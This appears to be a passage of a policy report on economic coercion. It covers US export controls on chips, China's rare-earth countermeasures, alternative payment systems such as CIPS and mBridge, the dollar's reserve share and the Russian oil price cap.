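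The case of Seagate, an American hard drive maker, showed how far back in a production process the rule could reach. After August 2020 its two competitors stopped selling to Huawei, but Seagate continued, and by September 2021 it had shipped about 7.4 million drives worth about $1.1 billion. Seagate had assumed that only the last stage of manufacturing counted. Commerce held that companies had to examine the whole process, and in April 2023 Seagate agreed to pay $300 million, then the largest penalty the department had imposed on its own. That was about 27% of the value of the sales, while the legal maximum was twice their value. Like BNP Paribas, Seagate settled, so no court ruled on the department's interpretation of the law.

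### From a company to a country, and from chips to machines

On 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, Commerce applied the FDPR to a whole country. One new version covered foreign-made goods bound for Russia if they appeared anywhere on the American control list, which includes many ordinary electronics. Another covered almost everything except food and medicine when the recipient was a listed military buyer. Commerce said it wanted to deprive Russia's defence, aerospace and maritime industries of technology. It added Belarus on 2 March.

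The controls of 7 October 2022 targeted China's AI industry and supercomputers. One version of the foreign direct product rule (FDPR) covered advanced chips going to China, another covered items for Chinese supercomputers, and a third applied to 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List. The Commerce Department said it was concerned that China would use the computing power to design weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its population. Unlike the Huawei rules, the chip rule applied even to buyers accused of nothing, so a hospital in Shanghai needed a licence for one of Nvidia's best chips just as an arms laboratory did.

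Commerce identifies advanced chips partly by their total processing performance (TPP), the trillions of operations a chip can perform each second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100 performs about 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 4,992, just over the limit of 4,800. The 2022 rule applied only if a chip also had fast connections to other chips, so Nvidia sold China a version of the A100 with slower connections. In October 2023 Commerce removed the condition about connection speed and extended the controls to other countries under American arms embargoes, and to companies based in those countries wherever they operate.

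The effect of each change depends on the chip and the buyer. These were the effects on chips that a Taiwanese foundry makes with American tools.

| Does the sale need an American licence? | Early 2020 | Late 2020 | Late 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone chip for Huawei | No | Yes | Yes |
| Phone chip for an unlisted Chinese company | No | No | No |
| Advanced AI chip for an unlisted Chinese company | No | No | Yes |
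| Phone chip for a shop in Moscow | No | No | Yes |

On 2 December 2024 Commerce announced new controls on the machines and memory that China would need to make AI chips itself. They covered high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that supplies data to AI processors. Only SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States made it in quantity. For chipmaking machines, Commerce also made the first of the FDPR's three tests easier to meet. A foreign machine now met it if it contained a chip made with American tools, as almost all chips are. The same day, Commerce added 140 companies and other organisations to the Entity List. It said it wanted to impair China's ability to make advanced chips for weapons and AI.

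President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, described the policy as "a small yard with a high fence", meaning tight controls on a few technologies. Dallas finds that practice differed greatly from this description. The United States had put more than 800 Chinese organisations on the Entity List and a related watch list since 1997, over 80% of them since 2018.

### Why allies copied the controls

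The Russia rule exempted countries that adopted similar controls of their own. The first 32 were the EU's members, Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan and New Zealand. A German company selling electronics to Russia needed permission only from Germany, while a South Korean company selling the same goods needed it from the United States. South Korea had hesitated to impose its own controls, but it agreed to in early March, and the United States then exempted it too.

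The exemption works because a country's companies face controls whether or not its government adopts them. If Seoul had refused, Korean exporters would have faced much the same restrictions, administered by American officials and enforced with American penalties. By agreeing, Seoul kept the power to make licensing decisions itself. The United States gained too, because Korean customs officers can inspect a shipment in Busan and American ones generally cannot. A common complaint about controls that bind only American firms is that foreign competitors take over the sales those firms give up. Dallas adds that the FDPR can prevent this.

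The offer has less force with allies whose cooperation the United States needs. The December 2024 rule on chipmaking machines exempted 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, which have the most important toolmakers outside the United States and had introduced their own controls in 2023. Those controls differed from the American ones, so the exemption still allowed some sales to China that American companies could not make. South Korea and Taiwan were not exempt.

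### What Washington withdrew, suspended or sold

President Biden's last large extension of the controls, the AI Diffusion Rule, was published on 15 January 2025 but never took effect. It would have required a licence for advanced AI chips almost anywhere in the world. Eighteen close allies would have had nearly free access, most other countries would have faced limits on quantity, and China and other arms-embargoed countries would have stayed largely shut out. The rule was meant to keep the largest AI data centres in the United States and allied countries and make it harder to pass chips on to China. Industry and foreign governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

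Commerce did not formally withdraw most of the rule until November 2026. In the meantime, companies did not know which parts still applied, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The withdrawal removed a control on model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model) but kept the worldwide scope of the FDPR for advanced chips. A foreign-made chip can therefore be under American jurisdiction wherever it is going, and Commerce can require licences for exports to another country without first extending the FDPR to that country.

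The Trump administration also greatly extended the controls on 30 September 2025, when its affiliates rule applied Entity List restrictions to any company owned 50% or more by listed parties. Previously, an unlisted subsidiary of a listed company could buy goods that its parent could not, provided it was a separate legal entity and did not pass them on. The new rule added listed parties' stakes together, so it covered a company owned 30% by one listed firm and 25% by another. OFAC had used a similar ownership test in its sanctions for years.

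This rule lasted about six weeks. China answered with export controls modelled partly on the FDPR, and after the two governments reached a trade truce, Commerce suspended the affiliates rule from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce office that runs export controls, extended the suspension to 10 January 2027 without giving a reason. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) linked the extension to the truce. If so, a control that Commerce had presented as closing a security loophole has become something to offer in trade talks, and the two-month extension gives negotiators little time.

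The administration also traded access to the chips themselves. In April 2025 it began to require licences for Nvidia's H20, which the company had designed to comply with the limits on sales to China. It reversed course in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from Chinese sales of the chip. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the much faster H200 in return for 25%. In January 2026 Commerce began to consider licence applications for such chips case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them, on conditions that included independent testing in the United States. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the limit that had barred the A100.

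Few H200s may now be going to China under these licences. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Nvidia has stopped selling them there, although it still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China last quarter. Nash (2026) describes documents in *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* showing that the administration had approved very large chip sales to Chinese companies. Both reports can be true because an approved licence does not oblige anyone to buy or sell.

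### Chips that Chinese companies rent

A company in Beijing can use AI chips without importing them, by renting time on chips in a Malaysian data centre over the internet. Export controls traditionally apply when goods move or change hands, so shipping chips to the data centre could be lawful even if a Chinese company was going to use all their computing power.

Commerce addressed this on 19 November 2026 with an interim rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre providing a significant volume of computing to companies based in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. If a data centre takes on such customers after the sale, its operator needs a licence even though the chips have not moved. Data centres that already served such customers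 have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or face restrictions on future supplies.

The threshold is a combined TPP of 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster. That equals about 760 H200s, a small number by the standards of frontier AI. Operators cannot avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's work among several sites, because the rule combines the TPP of data centres that share workloads. They also cannot rely on the de minimis rule, because American chips remain covered when built into a foreign server. Systems that recommend products or videos are exempt, which leaves much of the ordinary business of Chinese shopping and social media companies unaffected. The law firm considers some of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier rentals open to challenge.

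Commerce also began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it saw a high risk of diversion. American companies' own data centres in those countries are exempt if the exporter files reports, so the burden falls mainly on local and other foreign operators. In 2022 Washington had offered governments an exemption for adopting controls. In 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security warned that countries that tolerate evasion of American controls could face penalties, including import restrictions and tighter chip licensing.

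Commerce issued the rule, but *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the announcement from its Bureau of Industry and Security, says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. (An executive order has replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in the department's rules.) It is unusual for a regulator to announce that others wrote its rule, and the announcement came as Congress was questioning how Commerce had handled chip exports.

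Licences for data centres do little to stop smuggling, because smugglers do not apply for them. On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he now believes people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips. He said the supply chain is "very complicated" because Nvidia sells chips to other companies that build the computers (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony*, 2026). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). Most of these controls depend on what a seller knows, and each additional intermediary makes it easier for the seller to remain unaware of smuggling.

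### The bills attached to the defence act

Congress is now trying to take some of these decisions away from the president. In July 2026 Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, got his AI Overwatch Act into the Senate's version of the annual defence act (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). It was one of three export control measures aimed at China in the bill, and Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). In November House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a consensus for limits was growing. Lawmakers were promoting at least four chip export bills (Reuters, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*, 2026).

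None of the bills had become law by 4 December. Faisal reports that House and Senate leaders had agreed to put three of them into the defence act, and that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed on 3 December. Bloomberg expected the leaders to release the combined text within days. Both chambers must still pass the act and the president must sign it, but Congress has passed a defence act every year for more than half a century. Nvidia, with White House support, helped remove a similar measure from the previous year's act.

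The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. It also has provisions against renting advanced chips in overseas data centres, which would give the November rule firmer support in statute. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of Dutch and Japanese chipmaking machines, after giving those countries 150 days to bring their own controls into line. Negotiators have already replaced its complete ban on servicing restricted machines in China with a requirement that toolmakers such as ASML of the Netherlands get American permission. The third bill, the Chip Security Act, concerns tracking chips after export.

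The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress 30 days to block an export licence for the H200 and other advanced chips below the Blackwell class. A president could still offer Beijing those chips in a trade negotiation, but could no longer be sure of delivering them.

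## How have targets and allies responded?

The United States bargains with China over chips partly because China also has something to withhold. In October 2025 China threatened to restrict exports of the metals that go into magnets, car motors and missiles, and within weeks the United States suspended one of its export controls. No other response to American pressure has achieved so much so quickly. European governments forbade their companies to obey American sanctions on Iran, then set up a trading channel that completed a single deal. Iran responded to American pressure by closing a strait. Russia and China built payment systems that handle real transactions but cannot replace the dollar accounts in New York.

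### The European law against obeying American sanctions

In 1996 Congress passed laws threatening foreign companies that invested in Cuba or in Iranian oil and gas. The EU answered that November with Regulation 2271/96, usually called the blocking statute. It forbids European companies to comply with the American laws listed in its annex and requires European courts to ignore foreign judgments based on them. A company that loses money because of those laws can sue whoever caused the loss. A company that would suffer serious damage by defying the United States can ask the European Commission for permission to comply.

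The French oil company Total twice ran into American sanctions over the same Iranian gas field, South Pars. It signed a $2 billion contract there in 1997, and after European protests the Clinton administration waived the sanctions in May 1998. Total signed a second contract for the field in 2017. After the United States left the nuclear agreement, the EU added the restored sanctions to the annex of its blocking statute, effective in August 2018, but Total pulled out the same month. It had explained in May that American banks took part in more than 90% of its financing and that Americans held over 30% of its shares. It had spent less than €40 million on the project.

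European law gave Total the same protection both times, but the American threat had grown. In the 1990s Washington could choose from a list of fairly mild penalties, such as refusing export credits. By 2018 it could take away a bank's New York account, and Total could not operate without its banks. The European penalties were small. Each member state sets its own, and Germany's maximum fine is €500,000. SWIFT suspended Iranian banks in November 2018 even though the European law was in force.

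The EU's blocking statute gave one Iranian bank grounds to sue. Deutsche Telekom's German subsidiary cancelled the phone and internet contracts of Bank Melli's Hamburg branch in November 2018, shortly after the United States put the bank back on its sanctions list. In December 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the statute applies even if no American official has ordered the company to comply. A company may normally cancel a contract without giving a reason, but once the evidence suggests that it was obeying American sanctions, it must show that it had another motive. The court also allowed an exception if keeping the contract would cost the company disproportionately. National judges must consider whether it would, and Deutsche Telekom earned about half its revenue in the United States.

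The EU's blocking statute persuaded few companies to stay in Iran. Those that wanted to leave learned to cite commercial reasons. The statute worked best as a diplomatic protest in 1998, when Washington was willing to compromise.

### INSTEX and its one transaction

In January 2019, France, Germany and the United Kingdom set up INSTEX, a company in Paris meant to let Europe and Iran trade without sending money between them.

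Suppose a German firm sells €100,000 of medicine to a distributor in Tehran, and an Italian firm buys €100,000 of pistachios from an Iranian grower. Normally that takes two payments between Europe and Iran, one in each direction. Under INSTEX, the Italian buyer would pay the German seller, and the Tehran distributor would pay the pistachio grower through a partner company in Iran. Both sellers get their money, and no European bank has to deal with an Iranian one.

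The scheme works only if trade is roughly balanced. If the Italians bought just €20,000 of pistachios, INSTEX would have only €20,000 to give the German firm. Oil sales could have made up the difference, but European purchases of Iranian oil ended in May 2019, when the Trump administration cancelled sanctions waivers, according to Bourse & Bazaar's *Iran Trade Mechanism INSTEX is Shutting Down*. That year the EU sold Iran about €4.4 billion of goods and bought about €0.7 billion. The founders also limited INSTEX at first to food, medicine and medical devices, which American sanctions already exempted. Even so, a senior Treasury official warned that anyone associated with it could lose access to the American financial system.

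INSTEX completed only one transaction, a sale of blood treatment medication worth about €500,000, in March 2020. Its shareholders, by then ten European governments, closed it in March 2023, as WTOP's *Europe dissolves Iran trade system that never took off* (2023) reported.

A joint statement published by the UK government said that European exporters wanted to use INSTEX but that Iran had blocked every deal after the first for political reasons. Iran's foreign ministry replied that the Europeans had never put money or long-term credit into INSTEX, according to the Iranian newspaper Financial Tribune. The two accounts are compatible, because Iran wanted to sell oil or borrow against future sales, and INSTEX offered neither. Iran could already buy medicine through the few banks still willing to handle the payments, so it gained little by accepting INSTEX as Europe's side of the nuclear bargain.

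### What the new payment systems replace

Russia and China have mostly built new payment channels instead of disputing the legality of the sanctions. These systems serve different purposes, and none does everything that SWIFT and the New York banks do together.

Russia's central bank launched SPFS in 2014, when European politicians first discussed cutting Russia off from SWIFT. It only carries messages, so a Russian bank can use it to tell a bank in Bishkek to pay someone, but one of the two banks must still hold an account with the other, or both must use a third bank. SPFS works well inside Russia, where every bank has an account at the central bank. At the start of 2024 the central bank counted 159 foreign users in 20 countries, a tiny fraction of SWIFT's membership. The bank stopped publishing its list of users in 2022, presumably to protect them from sanctions.

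China's Cross-Border Interbank Payment System (CIPS), which opened in 2015, clears and settles payments in yuan, so it is closer to CHIPS in New York than to SWIFT. CIPS can also carry messages, but a large share of its transactions still rely on SWIFT for instructions, according to the research firm FXC Intelligence (2026).

The Istanbul firm buying machine parts and its supplier in Busan could have their banks settle the payment through CIPS, bypassing New York, but only if the supplier agreed to accept yuan instead of dollars.

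CIPS is growing quickly, though unevenly. Zhou's *MNCs drive expansion of China's CIPS* (2026) gives a total of 180.2 trillion yuan for 2025, only 3% more than in 2024. In the first ten months of 2026, CIPS handled 182.8 trillion yuan, according to Bloomberg calculations cited in 凤凰网's *CIPS前10个月交易182.8万亿元创新高，人民币国际化转向投资驱动* (2026). At that pace, the 2026 total would be about 22% above 2025's. At the end of August, CIPS had 211 direct participants and 1,642 indirect ones, which use it through a direct participant, according to 经济日报's *规模稳步增长，服务更多场景* (2026). CIPS averaged the equivalent of $133.5 billion a day in March 2026, then a record month, while CHIPS averaged about fifteen times as much in 2025.

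Avoiding sanctions explains only part of this growth. According to 凤凰网, Goldman Sachs estimated in May 2026 that bond investment made up 46% of cross-border yuan transactions and that China settled 30% of its goods trade in yuan, up from 13% in 2019. A fund manager in London who buys Chinese government bonds, for example, adds to CIPS's total without trying to escape any country's jurisdiction.

mBridge replaces both messaging and clearing, on a much smaller scale. It is a shared ledger on which central banks issue digital versions of their own currencies. A bank in Bangkok can swap digital baht for digital yuan and pass the yuan to a Chinese supplier's bank in one step, with no correspondent bank between them. The Bank for International Settlements, a Swiss-based institution owned by central banks, helped to develop mBridge with China, Hong Kong, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates, then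 left the project in October 2024. By mid-January 2026 mBridge had handled $55.49 billion in total, more than 95% of it in digital yuan, according to *People's Bank of China announces 12 new e-CNY operators in March 2026*. CIPS handled more than twice that on an average day in March.

A network that settles nearly all its transactions in one country's currency also gives that country a hub of its own. In mid-2026, China signed up 26 financial institutions for cross-border payments in digital yuan, according to The Next Web's *China signs up 26 financial institutions for digital-yuan cross-border payments*. A Thai or Emirati bank that uses these systems to reduce its dependence on the United States becomes more dependent on China.

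The European Central Bank plans the digital euro as electronic cash for shops, websites and payments between individuals, partly because Europeans rely so heavily on Visa and Mastercard. In October 2025 the bank said it could start a pilot in 2027 and issue the currency in 2029 if the EU passed the necessary law. The digital euro would let a sanctioned judge at the International Criminal Court pay in a Dutch supermarket without an American card company, provided that a European bank still let him have an account. It would not help a European exporter receive dollars.

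| System | Replaces SWIFT messaging? | Replaces dollar clearing? | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPFS | Yes, between its users | No | 159 foreign users in early 2024 |
| CIPS | Partly | Only if both sides accept yuan | 182.8 trillion yuan, January to October 2026 |
| mBridge | Yes | Only if both sides accept a member's currency | $55.49 billion in total by January 2026 |
| Digital euro | No | No | Not yet issued |

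Even a complete substitute would not protect a bank that still needed to clear dollars through New York. Chinese banks had been connected to CIPS for years when President Biden's 2023 order on Russia led many of them to turn Russian customers away. Only a bank with little dollar business, such as Bank of Kunlun, can use CIPS freely.

### China's rare-earth controls

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, several of which make magnets much stronger or help them work at high temperatures. China mines most of the world's supply and refines more than 90% of it, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Refining is the chokepoint, because ore from American and Australian mines has often gone to China for processing.

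On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets containing them. The seven include dysprosium and terbium, which are used in magnets for electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. Licences came slowly, and in May Ford stopped production at a Chicago plant for a week because it was short of magnets. The two governments agreed to cut tariffs that month, then clashed over chips and rare earths, and made a second deal in June. In the same round of bargaining, the United States withdrew new restrictions on selling chip design software to China.

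The April rule covered goods leaving China, as traditional export controls do. On 9 October, ten days after the United States extended the Entity List to subsidiaries of companies already on it, China announced controls on goods made abroad. If controlled Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of such a product's value, it would need a Chinese licence to be shipped from one foreign country to another.

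Under this rule, selling a $200,000 Japanese machine to Germany would require Beijing's permission if the machine contained as little as $200 of controlled rare-earth material. That threshold is 0.1% of the machine's value, compared with 25% under the American de minimis rule.

China also copied the foreign direct product rule (FDPR). A magnet made abroad using Chinese technology for mining, refining or magnet-making would need a licence even if it contained no Chinese material. Chinese officials would normally refuse licences for foreign military users, companies on China's control lists, and subsidiaries owned 50% or more by those companies. They would decide case by case on materials for making advanced chips and for AI research with possible military uses.

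The October rules would have extended China's power over rare earths to sales between foreign companies, such as a Korean company selling motors to a German one. That reach distinguishes control of a hub from an ordinary supplier's power. The rules would have been difficult to enforce, since few manufacturers know where the metal in each magnet came from, but China could have cut off supplies to any company it caught breaking them.

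Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff, then met Xi Jinping in South Korea on 30 October 2025. China suspended the October controls for a year, and the United States suspended its subsidiaries rule and some port fees and halved a tariff it had imposed over fentanyl. The 0.1% threshold was not due to take effect until 1 December, so China had bargained with a rule it had not yet had to enforce. It kept the April licensing system, which had done the damage.

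### Chips stuck between Nijmegen and Dongguan

The dispute over Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker, took place in the same weeks. Nexperia makes simple chips that cost a few cents each and go into almost every car. Its Chinese owner, Wingtech, had been on the Entity List since December 2024, so the new American rule on subsidiaries would have covered Nexperia too. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government used a Cold War law on scarce goods to give itself a veto over Nexperia's decisions, saying it feared the company would move technology and production out of Europe. A week later an Amsterdam court suspended the Chinese chief executive.

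China responded on 4 October by banning exports from Nexperia's factory in Dongguan. The company makes many of its silicon wafers in Hamburg, but it sent about 70% of its output to China to be cut into chips and packaged. Honda had to stop production at a plant in Mexico, and German carmakers warned that they might have to do the same. After the truce between Trump and Xi, China began to allow exports of the chips for civilian use, and on 19 November the Dutch government suspended its order.

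The Netherlands had legal authority over Nexperia's headquarters, but China's authority over the stage of production that carmakers could not quickly replace proved more useful in the short run. It did not end the dispute, because the Dutch side of the company had already stopped sending wafers to Dongguan, and each half of the supply chain was now blocking the other.

### The truce in late 2026

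On 9 November 2026 China extended its suspension of the October controls by two months, to 10 January 2027, according to the Reuters report in AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The suspended controls cover five further rare earths, some refining technology, and some battery and graphite materials, and include the rules on foreign-made goods. The United States extended the suspension of its subsidiaries rule to the same date. China's separate suspension of limits on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States now runs to 27 January, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026).

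Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they agreed to maintain the truce, while EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) found no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or technology. They promised to keep talking but did not settle what happens after January. Washington issued its rule on rented chips at almost the same time, and analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected it to strain relations. China's suspension was still in place at the start of December.

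The economist Brad Setser argues in *Weaponizing Interdependence* that China's success set a more important precedent than Trump's tariffs did. China got the United States to roll back tariffs and narrow some proposed export controls, whereas the EU had accepted high tariffs to keep its access to the American market. China used its control of supply chains but not its large holdings of American bonds, which suggests to Setser that financial claims are harder to use as leverage than people assume.

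China's successful use of rare earths as leverage has also pushed the United States to subsidize its own supply. In July 2025 the Pentagon bought a stake in MP Materials, which runs the main American rare-earth mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price of $110 a kilogram for its main magnet metals. Private investors had long avoided such projects because Chinese producers could undercut them. New refineries and magnet plants take years to build, so China's threat to restrict supplies will stay effective for some time, but each use of it makes the subsidies easier to justify.

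### Closing a strait

Iran had no comparable industry to use against the United States. After American and Israeli strikes in 2026, it closed the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carried about a fifth of the world's oil. Closing the strait required missiles, drones and a coastline, but no legal authority over companies or cooperation from banks.

The United States exhausted its economic measures within weeks, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Conflict-Driven Chokepoint Disruptions* (2026), and none of them opened another route for the oil. Sanctions work by making companies afraid to act, and the tanker owners were already afraid of being attacked. But closing a strait is much cruder than disconnecting a bank, because it hurts neutral buyers and the country that closes it. Iran's own oil exports collapsed.

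Iran found a way to be selective by demanding tolls from ships. FXC Intelligence reports that analysts linked March's jump in CIPS traffic partly to large toll payments in yuan. If they are right, a country shut out of dollar clearing used a physical chokepoint to bring business to an alternative payment system.

### Why a small alternative can matter

CIPS handles a small fraction of the business that passes through New York, so it may seem too small to weaken American power. A standard model from trade economics suggests otherwise. Suppose a country buys financial services from several foreign providers, and a number σ (greater than 1) measures how easily it can substitute one for another. A higher σ means easier substitution. In the model, the price P of the whole basket follows

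P^(1−σ) = sum over providers of b × p^(1−σ)

where p is a provider's price and b reflects how much buyers value its service. Each provider's term, as a fraction of the sum, equals its share of spending. If a hub with share s withdraws, the sum shrinks to (1−s) of its old value and the basket becomes more expensive. The same budget then buys only this fraction of what it bought before:

(1−s)^(1/(σ−1))

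With σ = 3 the exponent is one half, so the fraction of real consumption of these services that the country keeps is the square root of the share of spending that doesn't go to the hub. If the hub accounts for 95% of spending, the country keeps √0.05, or about 22%, and loses 78%. If the hub accounts for 80%, the country keeps √0.20, or about 45%, and loses 55%.

| Hub's share | Loss if σ = 3 | Loss if σ = 1.78 |
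|---|---|---|
| 95% | 78% | 98% |
| 90% | 68% | 95% |
| 80% | 55% | 87% |
| 50% | 29% | 59% |

At σ = 3, a drop in the hub's share from 95% to 80% reduces the target's loss by 22 percentage points, while a drop from 50% to 35% reduces it by only 10. The first competitor to a near-monopoly therefore weakens the hub's power more than later ones do.

*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) uses the same formula, written as a rise in price, as part of its measure of how much a powerful state could hurt firms in another country. Clayton and colleagues find that American power depends heavily on finance, while almost all Chinese power comes from manufacturing. The United States and its allies often control more than 80% or 90% of the financial services that a country imports. Clayton and colleagues conclude that if that share fell from 90% to 80%,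 the coalition would lose an enormous amount of power. China would gain less, because a provider with 10% of the market is easy to do without.

For finance they set σ at 1.78, since good substitutes are hard to find. At that value, as the last column shows, the target loses most of its foreign financial services whether the hub has 95% or 80%. The alternative still helps, since the target keeps 13% of its former consumption when the hub has 80%, compared with 2% when it has 95%.

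Clayton and colleagues' full measure gives a smaller loss because it includes domestic banks. Suppose firms in an invented country spend 5% of their input budget on financial services and buy a tenth of those services abroad. With the values Clayton and colleagues use, losing a coalition that supplied 95% of the foreign part would cost the firms about 9% of their profits. If an alternative held a fifth of the foreign market, leaving the coalition with 80%, the loss would be just under 5%, roughly half as much.

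The calculation assumes that the other providers are free to take the business. But a Chinese bank that would drop the target to protect its New York account should be counted on the American side, so CIPS's volume overstates how much of an alternative it offers a sanctioned country. The data are from 2019, and the model leaves out the time it takes to open accounts and build trust with a new bank. Clayton and colleagues acknowledge that their broad categories hide narrow dependencies such as rare earths, so their figures probably understate China's power.

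Setser's doubts about finance conflict with this less than they seem to. He points out that Russia kept fighting after the West froze its reserves and cut off new lending, because it could still sell oil. Clayton and colleagues estimate how much firms would lose, which limits what a government could demand of them, but a targeted government that cares enough about a war may accept the loss.

### Has coercion weakened the dollar?

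In the simplest version of their model, every country finds it best to abandon the hegemon's financial system completely, and all end up poorer. Nothing like that has happened. Farrell and Newman give a milder warning, that coercion gives targets and even allies a reason to leave. This is harder to test because the usual measures of the dollar's position give conflicting results.

The dollar's share of the world's foreign exchange reserves fell from nearly 71% in 2001 to about 56.8% at the end of 2025, the lowest since 1994, according to ProPakistani's *US Dollar's Share of Global Reserves Falls to 30-Year Low* (2026). EconoTimes' *Dollar's Reserve Share Slips to 56.70% as Central Banks Expect More Gold* (2026) reported that it had slipped to 56.70% by the second quarter of 2026. But most of the decline, about 12 of the 14 percentage points, came before the West froze Russia's reserves. The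 share was already down to about 59% at the end of 2021.

Exchange rates can also lower the dollar's share of reserves without any central bank intending it. When the euro rises, the euros that central banks already hold are worth more in dollars, so the dollar's share falls even if none of them sells dollars. In the second quarter of 2025 the share fell from 57.79% to 56.32%, and the IMF's *Dollar's Share of Reserves Held Steady in Second Quarter When Adjusted* (2025) attributed 92% of that drop to exchange rates.

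The yuan has not gained the share of reserves that the dollar lost. It makes up only about 2% of reserves, less than at its peak in 2022, according to Bursa's *The US dollar continues to dominate central bank foreign exchange reserves*. Gold is better evidence that sanctions changed behaviour. Central banks bought more than 1,000 tonnes in each of the three years from 2022, about twice their earlier pace, and no foreign government can freeze gold that a country stores at home. Central banks may also buy less dollar debt in future. *For the First Time, Central Banks Plan to Hold Fewer Dollars* (Mann, 2026) reports a 2026 survey of ninety central banks and wealth funds in which, for the first time, more planned to cut their dollar holdings over the next decade than to raise them, though announcing a plan does not commit them to it.

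Reserve statistics may be a poor measure of whether governments are moving away from the dollar. Setser and Alex Etra argue in the Council on Foreign Relations' *De-reservification, Not De-dollarization* (2026) that governments have moved their dollars to state banks and pension funds, which those statistics leave out. About 70% of the offshore foreign-currency assets of China's commercial banks are in dollars, compared with 55% of China's official reserves in 2019, the last year for which it disclosed the share. China has also moved reserves from American custodians to European ones, which can reduce its exposure to American law while letting it keep its dollars. Setser and Etra do not give a motive, but the move would make it harder for the United States to freeze the money without European help.

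The dollar looks stronger in payments than before. It accounted for 51% of the value of payments on SWIFT in June 2026, according to FXC Intelligence, up from about 40% in January 2022, though changes in how banks send euro payments probably explain some of the rise. The euro had 22%. The yuan had 3.26% in August, down from a peak of 4.7% in July 2024, according to EconoTimes' *PBOC Governor Says Yuan Ranks Third Under Broader Payment Measure* (2026).

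These figures come from SWIFT, so they miss payments that leave the network to avoid sanctions. The yuan's share on SWIFT fell while traffic on CIPS was reaching records. Ding (2026) reports in *Yuan Ranks Third in Global Payments Under Broader Measure, PBOC Chief Says* that Pan Gongsheng, the governor of China's central bank, puts the yuan at 6% to 7% of global payments if CIPS and banks' internal transfers are counted. Pan has an interest in a high number, but it is plausible that the yuan's share is higher than SWIFT's data show.

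The shift from the dollar to the yuan is clearest in trade finance. The dollar's share of trade finance on SWIFT fell from 86% at the end of 2020 to a little over 80% in 2025, while the yuan's rose from about 2% to roughly 7%. China's central bank now ranks the yuan second in the world for trade finance. Russia's move to the yuan explains some of this change. Low Chinese interest rates also contributed, because they made the yuan cheap to borrow when dollar loans were expensive, which would have attracted importers even without sanctions.

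## What has limited these powers?

Building a rival payment system takes years, and most targets cannot do it at all. Any quicker restraint has to come from the network itself, the people who run it, or the laws and courts of the state using it. SWIFT and dollar clearing are a biased sample for judging such restraints, because they became famous only when governments used them for coercion. The comparison should also include the oil market, which governments have tried to use the same way with little success, and the internet's address system, which they have mostly left alone.

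### Oil has many sellers, but its services have hubs

In October 1973 Arab oil producers stopped selling to the United States and the Netherlands to punish them for supporting Israel. The oil companies sent the embargoed countries crude from Iran, Venezuela and elsewhere, and supplied their other customers with Arab crude, so the embargoed countries ended up about as short of oil as everyone else. Most of the damage came from cuts in production, which roughly quadrupled the price within three months for friendly and hostile countries alike.

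Farrell and Newman would expect this result, since the oil market has no single point of control. Much the same happened after the EU stopped importing most Russian crude in December 2022. Russia instead sold it to India, which had bought hardly any before the war and soon got more than a third of its crude from Russia.

But a cargo of oil also needs a tanker, insurance and a way to pay, and those markets are much more concentrated. Twelve mutual insurers, most with close ties to London, cover about 90% of the world's ocean-going shipping. From December 2022 the G7 countries and the EU let their insurers and shipowners handle Russian crude bound for other countries only if it sold for $60 a barrel or less. If an Indian refinery offered $70, a Greek tanker with London insurance could not carry the oil. Russia had to accept $60 or find a tanker owned and insured outside the G7 and EU. In early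 2023 it sold some oil under the cap while it assembled a fleet of several hundred old tankers with obscure insurance.

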